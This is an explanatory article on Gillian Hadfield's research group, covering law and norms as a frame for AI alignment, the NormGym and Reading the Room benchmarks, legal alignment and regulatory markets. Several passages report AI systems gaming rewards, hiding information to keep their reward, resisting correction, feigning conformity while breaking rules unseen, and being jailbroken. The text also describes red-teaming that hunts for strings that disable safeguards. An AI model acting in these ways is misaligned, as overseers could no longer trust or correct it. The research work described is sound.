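# Gillian Hadfield's AI alignment and governance group at Johns Hopkins

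## What is the group, and why does it treat alignment as a problem of law and norms?

The Normativity Lab at Johns Hopkins University, led by the economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, studies how human communities make and enforce rules and how AI systems might learn to follow them. The group works on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with what people want and value. Much alignment research tries to learn what an individual user or developer prefers, whereas Hadfield starts from the community and its rules. Her reasons come from work on contracts and legal order that she began decades before she wrote about AI.

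### People, money and company ties

Hadfield has a law degree and a doctorate in economics from Stanford, where she wrote her dissertation on long-term contracts under Paul Milgrom. She taught at the University of Southern California from 2001 to 2018 and then moved to the University of Toronto. She was the first director of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society from 2019 to 2023, according to her Vector Institute profile. In 2024 she joined Johns Hopkins, with a joint appointment in the Department of Computer Science and the School of Government and Policy.

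The Normativity Lab has four research scientists and postdoctoral fellows, eight doctoral students, two undergraduates and two staff. Their training ranges from reinforcement learning and computational linguistics to psychology and law, and a few study at other universities. Part of the lab's funding comes through fellowships. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, gave Hadfield an AI chair with dedicated research funds in 2022. She was the first social scientist at the Vector Institute, a Toronto AI centre, to hold one (University of Toronto Faculty of Law, 2022). Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, made her a senior fellow of its AI2050 programme in 2023. CIFAR also supports one of the lab's postdoctoral fellows, and the US National Science Foundation supports one of its doctoral students.

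In September 2026 Hadfield, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo co-directed a fellowship on governing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. The call for applications, which Opportunity Desk (2026) reprinted, rests on the premise that societies must build new institutions for AI as well as adapt the ones they have. Early-career researchers and practitioners spent three weeks in Washington, from 8 to 25 September according to Global Fisayo's copy of the call. The plan included lectures, seminars and guests from AI companies, government and civil society, with group projects at the end.

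Hadfield was a senior policy adviser at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and is now a part-time visiting researcher at Google. She discloses both ties on her website. They matter because her proposals, including licensed private regulators and a register of AI models, would apply to firms like OpenAI and Google. She also promotes AI policy with a non-profit called Fathom.

### Law as an invention

In *Rules for a Flat World* (2017), Hadfield treats law as a technology that people invented and can therefore redesign. She focuses on legal infrastructure, meaning the rules, institutions and processes that produce and apply laws, as distinct from what the laws require. For a speed limit, the infrastructure includes the legislature that sets it, the courts that hear disputes about it and the licensing rules that determine who may argue in those courts.

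Hadfield argues that this infrastructure has not kept up with technology. It is too slow, too costly and too local for a complex global economy, and it does little about poverty and oppression in developing countries. She wants to change how law is supplied, whereas critics of slow and expensive law usually want less of it. Under her proposal, private providers would compete to offer legal services and even rules, and public bodies would oversee the providers.

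One working precedent in the book comes from England and Wales, where nine approved regulators of legal services operate under a single Legal Services Board. A reader commenting on Nintil's *Comments on Rules for a Flat World* (2017) found no other existing private system from the UK or the EU in the book. If that reader is right, the book's European precedent is limited to lawyers. Hadfield later developed the idea into regulatory markets, her plan for overseeing AI companies.

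Hadfield's complaint goes beyond cost and speed. Speaking to USC Gould, the law school where she then taught, she interpreted the Brexit vote and the 2016 US election as signs of strain in the legal system. She said large groups of people were saying "We don't feel like we're a part of those rules being made." People who feel that way have less reason to help uphold the rules, and in Hadfield's theory of law that help is essential.

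### Why law needs ordinary people

Hadfield and the Stanford political scientist Barry Weingast reject the view, held by most economists and political scientists, that law is whatever a government enforces. *What is Law?* (2011) begins from three premises about a legal order: people's behaviour mostly follows a classification of acts into wrongful and not wrongful, an identifiable body chose that classification deliberately, and wrongful acts carry a penalty. None of these premises requires police. On their account, medieval Iceland, the merchant guilds and Gold Rush California all had something recognisable as law without a central force to impose it.

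Hadfield's writing on AI often uses two terms from this work. A norm is a community rule that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and that members uphold by how they react. A sanction is any penalty for breaking a norm, from a fine to disapproval or exclusion. Law is a special case of norms in which someone has the job of deciding which behaviour is acceptable.

Hadfield and Weingast use a small model of two buyers and one seller to show how such an order could be stable. The seller takes a price P in advance and can save the delivery cost c by cheating one of the buyers. A buyer can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. The seller gives next period's income a weight of δ relative to today's. Cheating is profitable when c is greater than δP/(1+δ) if only the cheated buyer stops buying, and when c is greater than 2δP/(1+2δ) if both do. With a price of 100 and δ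 at 0.9, the thresholds are about 47 and 64. A seller with a delivery cost of 55 will therefore cheat a buyer who acts alone but deal honestly with two who act together.

The second buyer has lost nothing, so she needs a reason to give up a purchase to punish a seller who cheated someone else. She also needs to know that the other buyer sees the act as cheating, but in the model, each buyer's view of what counts as a breach is private. To act together, they need a public classification that both consult, and each must know that the other consults it. A court can supply one, and so could the Law Speaker of medieval Iceland. The second buyer will join the boycott if the shared classification protects her own interests often enough to justify giving up the purchase. Joining also shows the others that she still supports the arrangement. If she stays out, they conclude that it has collapsed, and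 that belief causes it to collapse.

In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) use this to derive features that philosophers of law usually treat as ideals. The rules must be public, clear and stable, or the buyers cannot predict each other's behavior. They must be general enough for people to reason from old cases to new ones, because no one can write down every case in advance. The process must be neutral and open to argument, or a buyer with unusual circumstances has no reason to expect protection.

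I find the derivation of these features the most useful part of the theory, but Hadfield and Weingast acknowledge a gap in it. The classification only has to serve the people whose help is needed for punishment, so this mechanism doesn't protect a group whose cooperation nobody needs. Hadfield and Weingast also concede that they cannot yet say how to build legal order where none exists.

Hadfield uses the term "normative infrastructure" for the institutions and practices by which a community decides what its norms are and enforces them. These include courts and guilds, as well as gossip, boycotts and disapproving looks.

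### Contracts with gaps, rewards with gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) applied this thinking to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was then a computer scientist at Berkeley and OpenAI. The paper, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2019, starts with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. The designer writes a reward function, which assigns a value to each action in each situation. Misalignment arises when that function differs from what people value. For example, OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points and never finish the race.

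Economists know a similar problem from employment and trade. A principal hires an agent to pursue the principal's goals, but nobody can write the perfect contract, which would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A contract with such gaps is called incomplete, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say practically all contracts are incomplete. They match the reasons for these gaps with reasons why reward functions go wrong.

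| Why contracts have gaps | The counterpart in reward design |
|---|---|
| The drafters cannot think of every contingency | Designers overlook features of the world, and harmful side effects follow |
| Thinking and drafting cost money | So does engineering a more detailed reward |
| A court cannot observe or verify some facts | No known technique can teach the system some goals |
| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | Designers plan to revise the reward later |
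| The parties expect a court to settle disputes | Designers leave some decisions to a third party |
| One side gains by keeping silent | Designers may hide information from a system to improve its learning; an advanced system might hide information to keep its present reward |

If the parallel holds, reward functions will normally be faulty, and designers should plan for that. Economic theory holds that when an employer can measure only part of a job, strong rewards for that part pull effort away from the rest. This is why Milgrom and Bengt Holmström defended paying teachers a fixed salary instead of a bonus for test scores. By the same logic, a self-driving car may need a weaker reward for speed than engineers could give it, because courtesy to other drivers is hard to score.

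Another result is that when a contract cannot cover the important decisions, it may be best to sell the business to the person making them. The AI equivalent is to give a system information about the wider effects of its work. For example, an algorithm that tags photographs for a social network might also learn from lost users and bad publicity.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are more tentative about powerful systems that might resist changes to their goals. They suggest, for instance, that a system's willingness to ask for human input could be a sign of good alignment, since a badly aligned system would lose more by being corrected. But they note that a system could ask often about harmless choices and never about the ones that matter.

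The central argument is legal and builds on an example that Dario Amodei and colleagues posed in 2016. A robot earns a reward for moving boxes across a room. It trained in an empty room, but now there is a vase of water in its path. Its reward function does not cover vases, so the robot knocks the vase over. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box and told nothing about vases, would walk around it.

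The written terms are the same in both cases, but courts and customs read into the person's contract an implied term against breaking the employer's things. A worker who ignores it may have to pay for the vase, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they make the deal, so neither needs to list every hazard. The same customs also protect the worker, who would be excused from finishing the job if the employer locked her out. The robot has only its reward function, with no implied terms or customs to add to it.

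Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that adding vases to the list, or penalising any disturbance of the room, would not fix this. If the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently, the worker should go straight through. But if the vase is sacred, and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery, the right action depends on what their community would condemn, and no general rule about vases can determine that. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider writing a community's norms into the machine as hopeless as writing the complete contract.

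They propose to build two abilities instead. The system should predict whether the community around it would judge an act wrongful, and count that predicted judgment against the act when it chooses what to do. People seem to acquire both abilities early. Very young children will criticise someone for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game they have just learned, and between the ages of two and three they come to understand that a rule can apply in one setting but not in another. Hadfield's lab now studies these abilities under the name normative competence.

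This research programme differs from learning what individuals prefer, because a norm is a stable pattern in a group and may not match any single member's wishes. The 2018 paper calls the idea a conjecture and contains no experiment or working system.

### What later researchers took from it

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assumed that designers cannot list everything they value, and asked how much harm the omissions cause. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, but a robot maximises a score built from only some of them. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually means reducing another. They proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the score ends at its lowest possible value.

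Under further conditions, the person ends up worse off without limit. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to decrease by a large amount.

Their example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to zero, for a total of about 14.1. In the simulation, value rises at first and then falls, so an early check would have found nothing wrong.

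Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies: forbid the robot to change anything its score omits, or let the person revise the score often. The second works only if the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly compared with human reactions. Both remedies involve only one person and one robot, with no role for courts or customs, so the theorem supports the 2018 account of the problem but doesn't test its proposed solution.

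*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stanczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025), which has seventeen authors including Hadfield, applies the contract analogy to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Developers commonly train LLMs by showing people pairs of answers and asking which is better. A second model learns to predict these choices, and its predictions become the reward. In the analogy, the reward is the contract, and its gaps are easy to find. Raters may favour long answers, so the LLM learns to pad. An instruction to avoid "harmful bias" gives little guidance, because the meaning of both words depends on the setting.

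Stanczak and colleagues want to use social norms, welfare economics and law to help fill such gaps, though they deliberately leave the technical details to others. They also warn, as the 2018 paper does not, that the contract analogy, taken literally, hides the question of who writes the terms, because it suggests two clearly defined parties who need only finish the drafting. They want the affected communities to take part in writing the terms.

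The third area of influence is legal scholarship. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, counts the paper among the most important earlier work on AI agents as an agency problem, and adds the common law of agency, which the paper left out. That law imposes a duty of loyalty on anyone who acts for another. The duty works as a very broad implied term, so the principal doesn't have to spell out every prohibition. Kolt remarks that translating this duty for machines is, on some level, the alignment problem.

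All of these works have ties to the original or to Hadfield. Two share an author with the original, and Kolt, who thanks Hadfield for comments, is affiliated with the Toronto institute she used to direct. The works show that the idea has led to further research, but they are weaker evidence that it has persuaded the field at large.

### Where the analogy strains

The human worker avoids the vase partly out of fear of the consequences, but an AI system has no wages to lose and no neighbours to face. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey on this point: "robots don't necessarily care about money." Designers could program a system to care about its own resources, but that would create the conflict of interest that agency law exists to control. Kolt adds that many failures of AI agents come from a lack of skill, which penalties don't fix, rather than from disloyalty. He acknowledges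 that AI agents can also deceive and manipulate their users, so motive is still a problem.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wrote that external penalties seem hard to transpose to AI, so they turned to an internal penalty, built into the system, for acts the community would condemn. I think this moves the problem more than it solves it, because someone still has to train the part that predicts condemnation and decide how much weight its predictions get against finishing the task. That predictor is another proxy for what people value, and whatever it misses may be neglected in the way Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe. It should still miss less than a list of forbidden acts would, since it can respond to cases that nobody listed.

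Shared culture is the other half of the human advantage, and on this point the 2018 example is out of date. The robot in that example had no information except its reward. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and if someone describes the boxes and the vase to it, it will suggest going around the vase. It can predict many implied terms without special training in norms.

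The guesses are less reliable where local rules differ from the ones most common in the training text. Stanczak and colleagues give the example of a model recommending a bar in a place that prohibits alcohol, and cite findings that existing models mostly reflect Western values. Norms also change after training ends, so a model trained mainly on pre-pandemic text could still treat remote work as unprofessional.

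Knowing a rule is also different from giving it weight. Users can get a model to produce harmful answers with carefully worded prompts, even though the model probably has the information that such answers are wrong. For language models, the second of the two abilities proposed in 2018, giving rules weight, looks harder to build.

Ordinary sanctions still affect one party, the company that makes or deploys the system. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield touch on this when they discuss the Google software that labelled photographs of Black people as gorillas. The software could not feel shame, but Google had to answer to its users, advertisers, investors and employees. In the two-buyer model, the company is the seller and can lose sales.

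## Can AI systems learn the rules of a community they enter?

In 2018, the idea that an AI system could predict what a community would condemn was only a conjecture. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, turned it into a research agenda. The essay is about AI agents, systems that plan and act on general instructions with little supervision. Agents that run shops, hire staff or advise city councils will constantly face questions about acceptable conduct, often with nobody watching. Hadfield's lab has begun testing whether language models can pick up unfamiliar norms, and on its main benchmark the best model succeeds a little over half the time.

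### Why values fixed in training fall short

Developers mostly settle a model's values before they release it. They train it on people's ratings, or on a written "constitution" of principles that it learns to apply to its own answers. Some also ask the public which principles to include. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell think these methods are worthwhile but treat values as facts to collect and store. They argue that a norm lasts only while people expect each other to punish the same acts, and that those expectations change. Hadfield said in an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, "Human values are not ground truth, they are the equilibrium." She added that a country's constitution makes sense only alongside the courts and arguments through which people keep interpreting it, and that a model's constitution has no such process.

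The 2018 remedy for incomplete contracts also has a problem, because the outside norms and laws that fill the gaps have gaps of their own. Suppose an AI agent picks suppliers for a large retailer, and its instructions mention only price, quality and reliability. A supplier's salesperson then sends emails disparaging a racial group. One community would want the agent to drop that supplier, while another would put free speech first and consider a salesperson's opinions irrelevant to trade.

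This criticism applies more to lists of rules than to recent practice. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that Anthropic's latest constitution discusses the limits of rigid rules, and that an approach favouring judgment should in principle cope better with change. But to judge well, a model still needs current information about what the people around it accept, which it has to get after training.

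### What normative competence requires

Normative competence is the ability to notice sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust one's own behaviour. Sanctions can be hard to notice, since a customer may simply stop ordering. The agent then has to connect the lost orders with something it did, perhaps raising prices during a shortage. It also has to predict how people would judge actions it has not tried, and know whom to ask when it is unsure. Experience in one community should make it easier to learn the rules of the next.

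Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell express this mathematically. An unknown community θ has three parts: a classification C that labels each action in each situation as permissible or not, a scheme σ for how members respond to violations, and a pattern of behaviour π* from which nobody gains by deviating alone. The agent starts with probabilities over the possible communities and revises them as it sees how people react. It is ε-competent if, across the communities it might enter, it performs within ε of an agent that knew θ from the start. If newcomers can discover a rule only by breaking it, ε cannot be zero, because the violation leaves them worse off than an agent that already knew the rule.

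An agent could score well on this measure by breaking rules whenever nobody would notice. The essay therefore defines normative compliance separately, as keeping to the community's norms even where a violation would go unpunished. "Sanction regret" measures compliance by counting the punishable acts an agent commits beyond those in the equilibrium. This addresses feigned conformity in theory, but in practice somebody would have to see the hidden violations to count them. In *Reading the Room*, a study from Hadfield's lab, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) warn that progress on normative competence could make deceptive conformity and manipulation easier.

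Neither measure accounts for whether a norm is good. In a segregated town, a perfectly compliant agent would help enforce segregation. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell rely on democratic institutions to change bad rules, and they want agents to distinguish a deliberate challenge to a norm from a mistake. They give no test for when an agent should make such a challenge.

Outdated norms are an easier case. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a machine trained on old children's stories, which may preserve parenting norms that people have dropped. An agent that reads people's current reactions should do better with outdated norms, but it would do no better with a cruel norm that people still enforce.

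For that, it would need something closer to what Seth Lazar's lab, also at Johns Hopkins, means by normative competence. *Alignment is normative competence in action*, from Lazar's MINT Research Lab, uses the term for the quality of a model's moral reasoning. The lab looks at whether a model notices what matters, ties its reasons to features of the case, draws a verdict from those reasons, and makes judgments that fit together. It mostly does not score the verdict itself, since reasonable people disagree about verdicts. The experiments from Hadfield's lab, which uses the same term, measure only how well a system fits in. A model could fit into the segregated town and fail Lazar's tests, or reason well about justice and never notice that everyone in the office takes off their shoes.

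### Institutions that AI agents could consult

A person who is unsure about a norm can ask a colleague or a lawyer. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell want equivalents that work at the speed of AI agents, some of them adapted from existing services. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, could also certify that an agent meets a standard of behaviour, and withdraw the certificate if it no longer does. Ratings like those on shopping sites could help others avoid agents with a bad record. Platforms already check uploads against registries of known child abuse images, and an AI tutor could use similar registries to avoid material that parents and teachers have rejected.

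Their new proposal is the Model Specification Institution. Its members, chosen by democratic procedures and not by AI developers, would write down what conduct is acceptable in some area of life. They would also produce training examples and run a service that agents could query during a task. Hard cases could go to a human jury, or to a model that predicts the jury's answer and is regularly checked against real verdicts. A retailers' association might set one up to commit its members' agents to ignoring political pressure over suppliers. A state might run one that confirms whether a court order exists.

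The essay also argues that AI agents should impose sanctions, for instance by refusing to deal with a firm that flouts the law. This is because, in Hadfield and Weingast's two-buyer model, cheating becomes more profitable if software replaces the human buyers and never joins a boycott. But an agent that misread a norm would punish someone who did nothing wrong, so the proposal depends heavily on how well agents read norms. The essay contains no experiments on this.

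### Why silly rules matter

The lab's experiments use silly rules, meaning enforced norms whose content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the idea with the example of the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers, and keep the arrows warm in smoke. Over nine foraging trips, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried and 9 used, and the men shot most of their game with a shotgun. An AI system that learned arrow-making by keeping only the useful steps would drop much of this. But the one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers, is mocked and does not socialise with the village.

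In the 2018 model, silly rules let members, including newcomers, find out with little loss whether the group enforces its rules at all. Members do not know how many of the others will punish a violation. In each interaction one member is the potential victim, another is a bystander, and an outsider breaks the rule unless the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 if not. Leaving aside what members give up to signal that they will punish, a member therefore gains on average from belonging only when more than half the members are punishers. Under a silly rule the victim gains and loses nothing, but everyone still learns whether the bystander was a punisher.

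The simulations used groups of 100, with 1,000 groups for each setting. When 60% of members were punishers and everyone was fairly sure of it, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with more of them shrank and collapsed more often. But when members became unsure of the share of punishers and signalling was only a small burden, about three-quarters of the groups in which 90% of interactions involved silly rules survived 250 time steps, with about 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often and lost most of their members. When the share of punishers actually fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules collapsed sooner, which was better for members, who were now losing by staying.

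This depends on the assumption that anyone who punishes violations of silly rules also punishes violations of important ones. If a town were strict about hats but lax about theft, a newcomer who saw it enforce its hat rules would wrongly expect it to be strict about theft too.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found another benefit in a later simulation, described in *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020). They put learning agents in a grid world where berries were worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous and reduced the value of every further berry to 1 point, but only after 100 steps, a delay that made the cause hard to find. Agents could also fire a "punishing beam" that took 35 points from the target. The shooter lost 20 points for firing at an innocent agent but gained a net 15 for hitting one that had broken a taboo.

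Some groups of agents had no taboo, some had a taboo on the poisonous berry, and some also had a "silly" taboo on a harmless berry. The poison taboo helped because agents learned to avoid punishment sooner than they could trace the poison to the berry. With the silly taboo added, they learned to enforce and follow the rules faster and more reliably, and did better in the middle stages of learning. In the final version of the paper, *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2022), the extra taboo raised overall returns. In DeepMind's account of the work, Köster and colleagues (2022) say the silly taboo helped because enforcement is a skill and the extra rule gave agents more chances to practice it.

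When one of these agents broke a taboo, the environment changed its colour so the others could see, and rewarded them for punishing it. The agents therefore never had to discover a norm. Discovering one from other people's reactions is harder, and invented silly rules are a good way to test this because a model can't recall them or deduce them from what would be useful.

### NormGym: learning a norm from sanctions

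In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test in which a newcomer enters a small simulated community, such as a café, with a hidden norm. The 50 norms cover where one may go (for example, which door to leave by), when to move, how to queue, and who may take which seat. The newcomer has its own errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Nothing physically stops it from breaking the norm, but anyone who does is marked for one step with a red X that everyone can see.

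The newcomer has 200 steps to watch, act and keep a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. The researchers then freeze that statement and run new episodes in both the same layout and an unfamiliar one. The shortest route always breaks the norm, and an episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer finishes the errand without any violations.

| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Errand completed, same layout |
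|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result per norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100.0% |

The four small open models scored between 0 and 4%. GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when the researchers told it the norm, so its main difficulty was finding the norm, not following it or completing the errand.

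The human score of 88.0% is based on the best result for each norm and does not describe a typical person. Fifty people each tried two of the 25 norms, so about four people attempted each one. Li and colleagues kept the best result because they wanted to show that people could solve the tasks.

The models' written statements improved quickly for about 50 steps and then levelled off, although violations continued to provide evidence. They improved most after the model's own violations, less after someone else's, and hardly at all after it observed others behaving acceptably. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that nobody could move within six squares of a member of another social group. It kept this rule while others made 173 such moves without a penalty, and revised it only after being penalized itself. Most human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on both watching others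 and their own violations. People in a real workplace would not long tolerate a newcomer who had to offend them to learn each rule.

Training helped a little. The researchers fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The best training method combined choosing permitted actions with judging whether other agents' actions broke the norm, and it raised joint success from 0 to 13.7%. The model still learned almost nothing from watching others. Nobody has yet reported the same training on a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time), so the result is limited evidence of what training could do for such models.

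### Reading the Room: copying without understanding

Wynn and colleagues used conversation instead of movement. A newcomer, the small model Gemma-3 4B, answers hard exam questions alongside two other models that share a hidden norm about how to write, such as including a check mark or saying "drendal" instead of "and". If the newcomer's message follows the norm, the others share their answers and reasoning, which improve its accuracy. Otherwise, they reply only "No response."

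A newcomer with nothing but a memory of the last ten debates largely failed to follow the norms, even when Claude Sonnet powered it. The researchers then added a separate component, a normative module, which edits the newcomer's draft before it goes out. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to resemble the other agents' messages, without stating any rule.
- Infer + Edit first writes down a rule and then applies it.
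- Theory of Mind keeps a running estimate of what each of the other agents believes the norm to be.
- Contrastive compares messages that followed the norm with ones that met a refusal.

The modules helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61% of the time on average. With Qwen3 8B, it began messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but followed the equivalent rule for "zorbax" only 1.6% of the time. A system that had grasped the idea of a required opening word should do about equally well with either word.

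Next the researchers gave individual members habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case. The better a module followed the real norm, the more of these habits it copied, and many modules copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. One module's written rule required the correct symbol and three irrelevant markers. Paying attention to refusals reduced the copying but did not stop it.

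Children also copy pointless actions, but less often when copying has a downside. To test whether the models would too, Wynn and colleagues capped messages at 200 words, told the newcomer and its module about the cap, and gave the other agents long-winded habits such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet. The modules kept copying, and with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model used in a module, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half.

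### How far the two studies agree

NormGym included a similar check with a different result. Li and colleagues gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit and retested GPT-5.6 Sol on only the eight norms it had already solved perfectly. The model never named the habit as the norm, and it kept a perfect score on six of the eight. This shows that the model can tell a norm from a habit where it learns well, but not whether it can do so where it struggles.

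The models also differed, since GPT-5.6 Sol is far more capable than the small models behind most of the *Reading the Room* results. The difference in signals may matter just as much. In the grid, a red X immediately marks whoever broke the norm, so the newcomer can see that a habit that never draws one is harmless. In the debates, the newcomer gets a refusal with no reason, and it cannot learn from the other agents' mistakes because they never break the norm. Moving around a grid also takes different skills from editing prose. Testing the same frontier models in both settings would help separate these explanations. The scores apply only to the models tested, and later models may do better.

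Both studies hold the norm fixed, although the agenda's main criticism of current training is that norms change. Neither requires the newcomer to sanction anyone or to choose between two communities with conflicting rules. The invented norms may make the scores too pessimistic, because a robot in a real care home could use background knowledge. But the scores may also be too optimistic, because real disapproval is often late, ambiguous or polite, and has no visible marker like the red X.

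### Using law as a guide

Law is easier to find than an unwritten norm, because someone has the job of writing it down and settling disputes about it. Legal alignment means using the content, methods or institutions of law to guide how AI systems behave. Hadfield contributes to this field but does not lead it. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) surveys the field. Noam Kolt of the Hebrew University and Nicholas Caputo of Oxford led the work, with Jack Boeglin and Cullen O'Keefe as core contributors, and Hadfield and Lazar are among the thirteen other authors. The recent papers it builds on also have lead authors other than Hadfield.

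The most direct approach is for AI systems to follow the rules that the law sets for people. An AI agent building a website, for example, would respect copyright as a human developer must, whether or not the statute binds software. Someone has to decide which country's law the agent should follow, since the user, the servers and the developer may be in different countries.

Another approach is to use legal methods. Suppose a model's instructions include "respect privacy" and a user asks it to unmask anonymous accounts. Like a judge, the model could look at how similar cases were decided and consider the instruction's purpose. The law also has rules for relationships of trust. An assistant that handles someone's money could follow the rules for human agents by staying within its authority, avoiding conflicts of interest, and asking for clarification when an instruction is unclear.

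These methods act on the AI system itself, whereas regulation acts on the companies that build and use it. Kolt and colleagues argue that law has a legitimacy that company-written principles lack, because in a democracy it comes from public institutions. Legislatures and courts also change the law over time, which partly meets Hadfield's objection to fixed values, provided developers update their systems to match.

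In NormGym, GPT-5.6 Sol went from 44.0% to 90.7% once it had the norm in words, which gives some idea of how much a written rule helps. But statutes are much vaguer than the rules of a simulated café, and law doesn't cover most of what a newcomer to a workplace has to learn. Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell support "law-following" AI but consider it insufficient. Kolt and colleagues themselves call legal alignment a lower bound for safe and ethical behaviour.

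Laws can be unjust, just as norms can be bad. People sometimes break a law for good reason, in an emergency or as civil disobedience, and legal systems can excuse or forgive some of these violations. Kolt and colleagues think that AI systems that never resisted a law could create worse problems than they solved, but they leave open how much resistance to allow.

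## Could licensed private regulators oversee AI companies?

An AI system will follow norms and laws only if its developer builds it to, so someone has to check on the developer. Hadfield proposes a regulatory market, in which government decides what outcomes AI companies must achieve and licenses competing private regulators to make sure they do. She and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, first applied the idea to AI in a December 2019 preprint, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. They revised the preprint as *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), which the law journal *Jurimetrics* published in 2026. Lawmakers have since used the idea in state law and a bill in Congress, but they have often dropped the requirement that companies take part.

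### The two gaps

The first problem, which Hadfield and Clark call the technical deficit, is that governments know too little about AI. The companies that build frontier models hold most of the knowledge about how those models behave, and trade secrecy protects it. A regulator can buy a car and crash-test it, but no university can afford to build a frontier model to see how it works. Rules on AI therefore tend to prescribe procedures. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires developers to assess and reduce risks but doesn't define how much risk is acceptable or how to measure it.

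Governments have mostly left the details to industry bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and this creates what Hadfield and Clark call a democratic deficit. In 1836 a private institute could write safety standards for steamboat boilers without much public debate, because everyone wanted to prevent explosions. But people disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm fair, and courts and legislatures normally settle such questions. ISO also charges people to read its standards. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen of them, under a licence that barred them from sharing the text.

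In a regulatory market, the government decides how much risk is acceptable, and private regulators find ways to measure and limit it. Existing "performance-based" regulation also sets outcomes, but it lets the regulated company choose the methods. Hadfield would give that choice to independent firms, which she now calls regulatory service providers.

Hadfield wants a market of private regulators because most of the methods for overseeing AI don't exist yet, and she doubts that public agencies can attract the money and engineers to invent them. The 2019 paper describes a hypothetical in which OpenAI's safety team leaves to become a start-up that sells regulation.

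### How a limit on bioweapon risk would work

Hadfield and Clark's most detailed example concerns red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find out what harm it can be made to do. With details from Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, it would go as follows:

1. Government sets the outcome. A model must not raise the risk that a non-state group develops a bioweapon above the risk from existing methods and tools that don't use AI.
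2. It announces when it will start licensing providers, and a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with one. This includes developers that publish their models for anyone to download.
3. Red-teaming firms apply for licences. A government expert group judges whether a firm's tests justify "high confidence" that skilled attackers could not get useful help from a model that passes. The group decides what counts as high confidence and may later replace this principle with numbers.
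4. Each developer picks a licensed provider and pays it. Developers can compare providers on cost and efficiency, and can switch.
5. The provider turns the outcome into specific requirements and tests the model against them. It might, for instance, use another AI system to search for strings of characters that disable the model's safeguards.
6. A developer in good standing with its provider is in good standing with the government. A developer that has no provider, or fails to satisfy the one it has, faces penalties.
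7. Government keeps checking the providers. If one's methods no longer achieve the outcome, it can lose its licence, and its customers have to go elsewhere.

AI companies already hire outside red-teamers such as METR and Apollo Research. The proposal would require them to hire a licensed one and let the government revoke the license of any that did poor work.

A private regulator could also hold licences in several countries. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven regulators of facial recognition, six that use data audits or statistical tests and one that uses jury-like panels of people. A country that distrusts the panels could refuse to license that regulator. A company could still enter several markets through one regulator, without those countries having to agree on a common standard.

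### A partial precedent in finance

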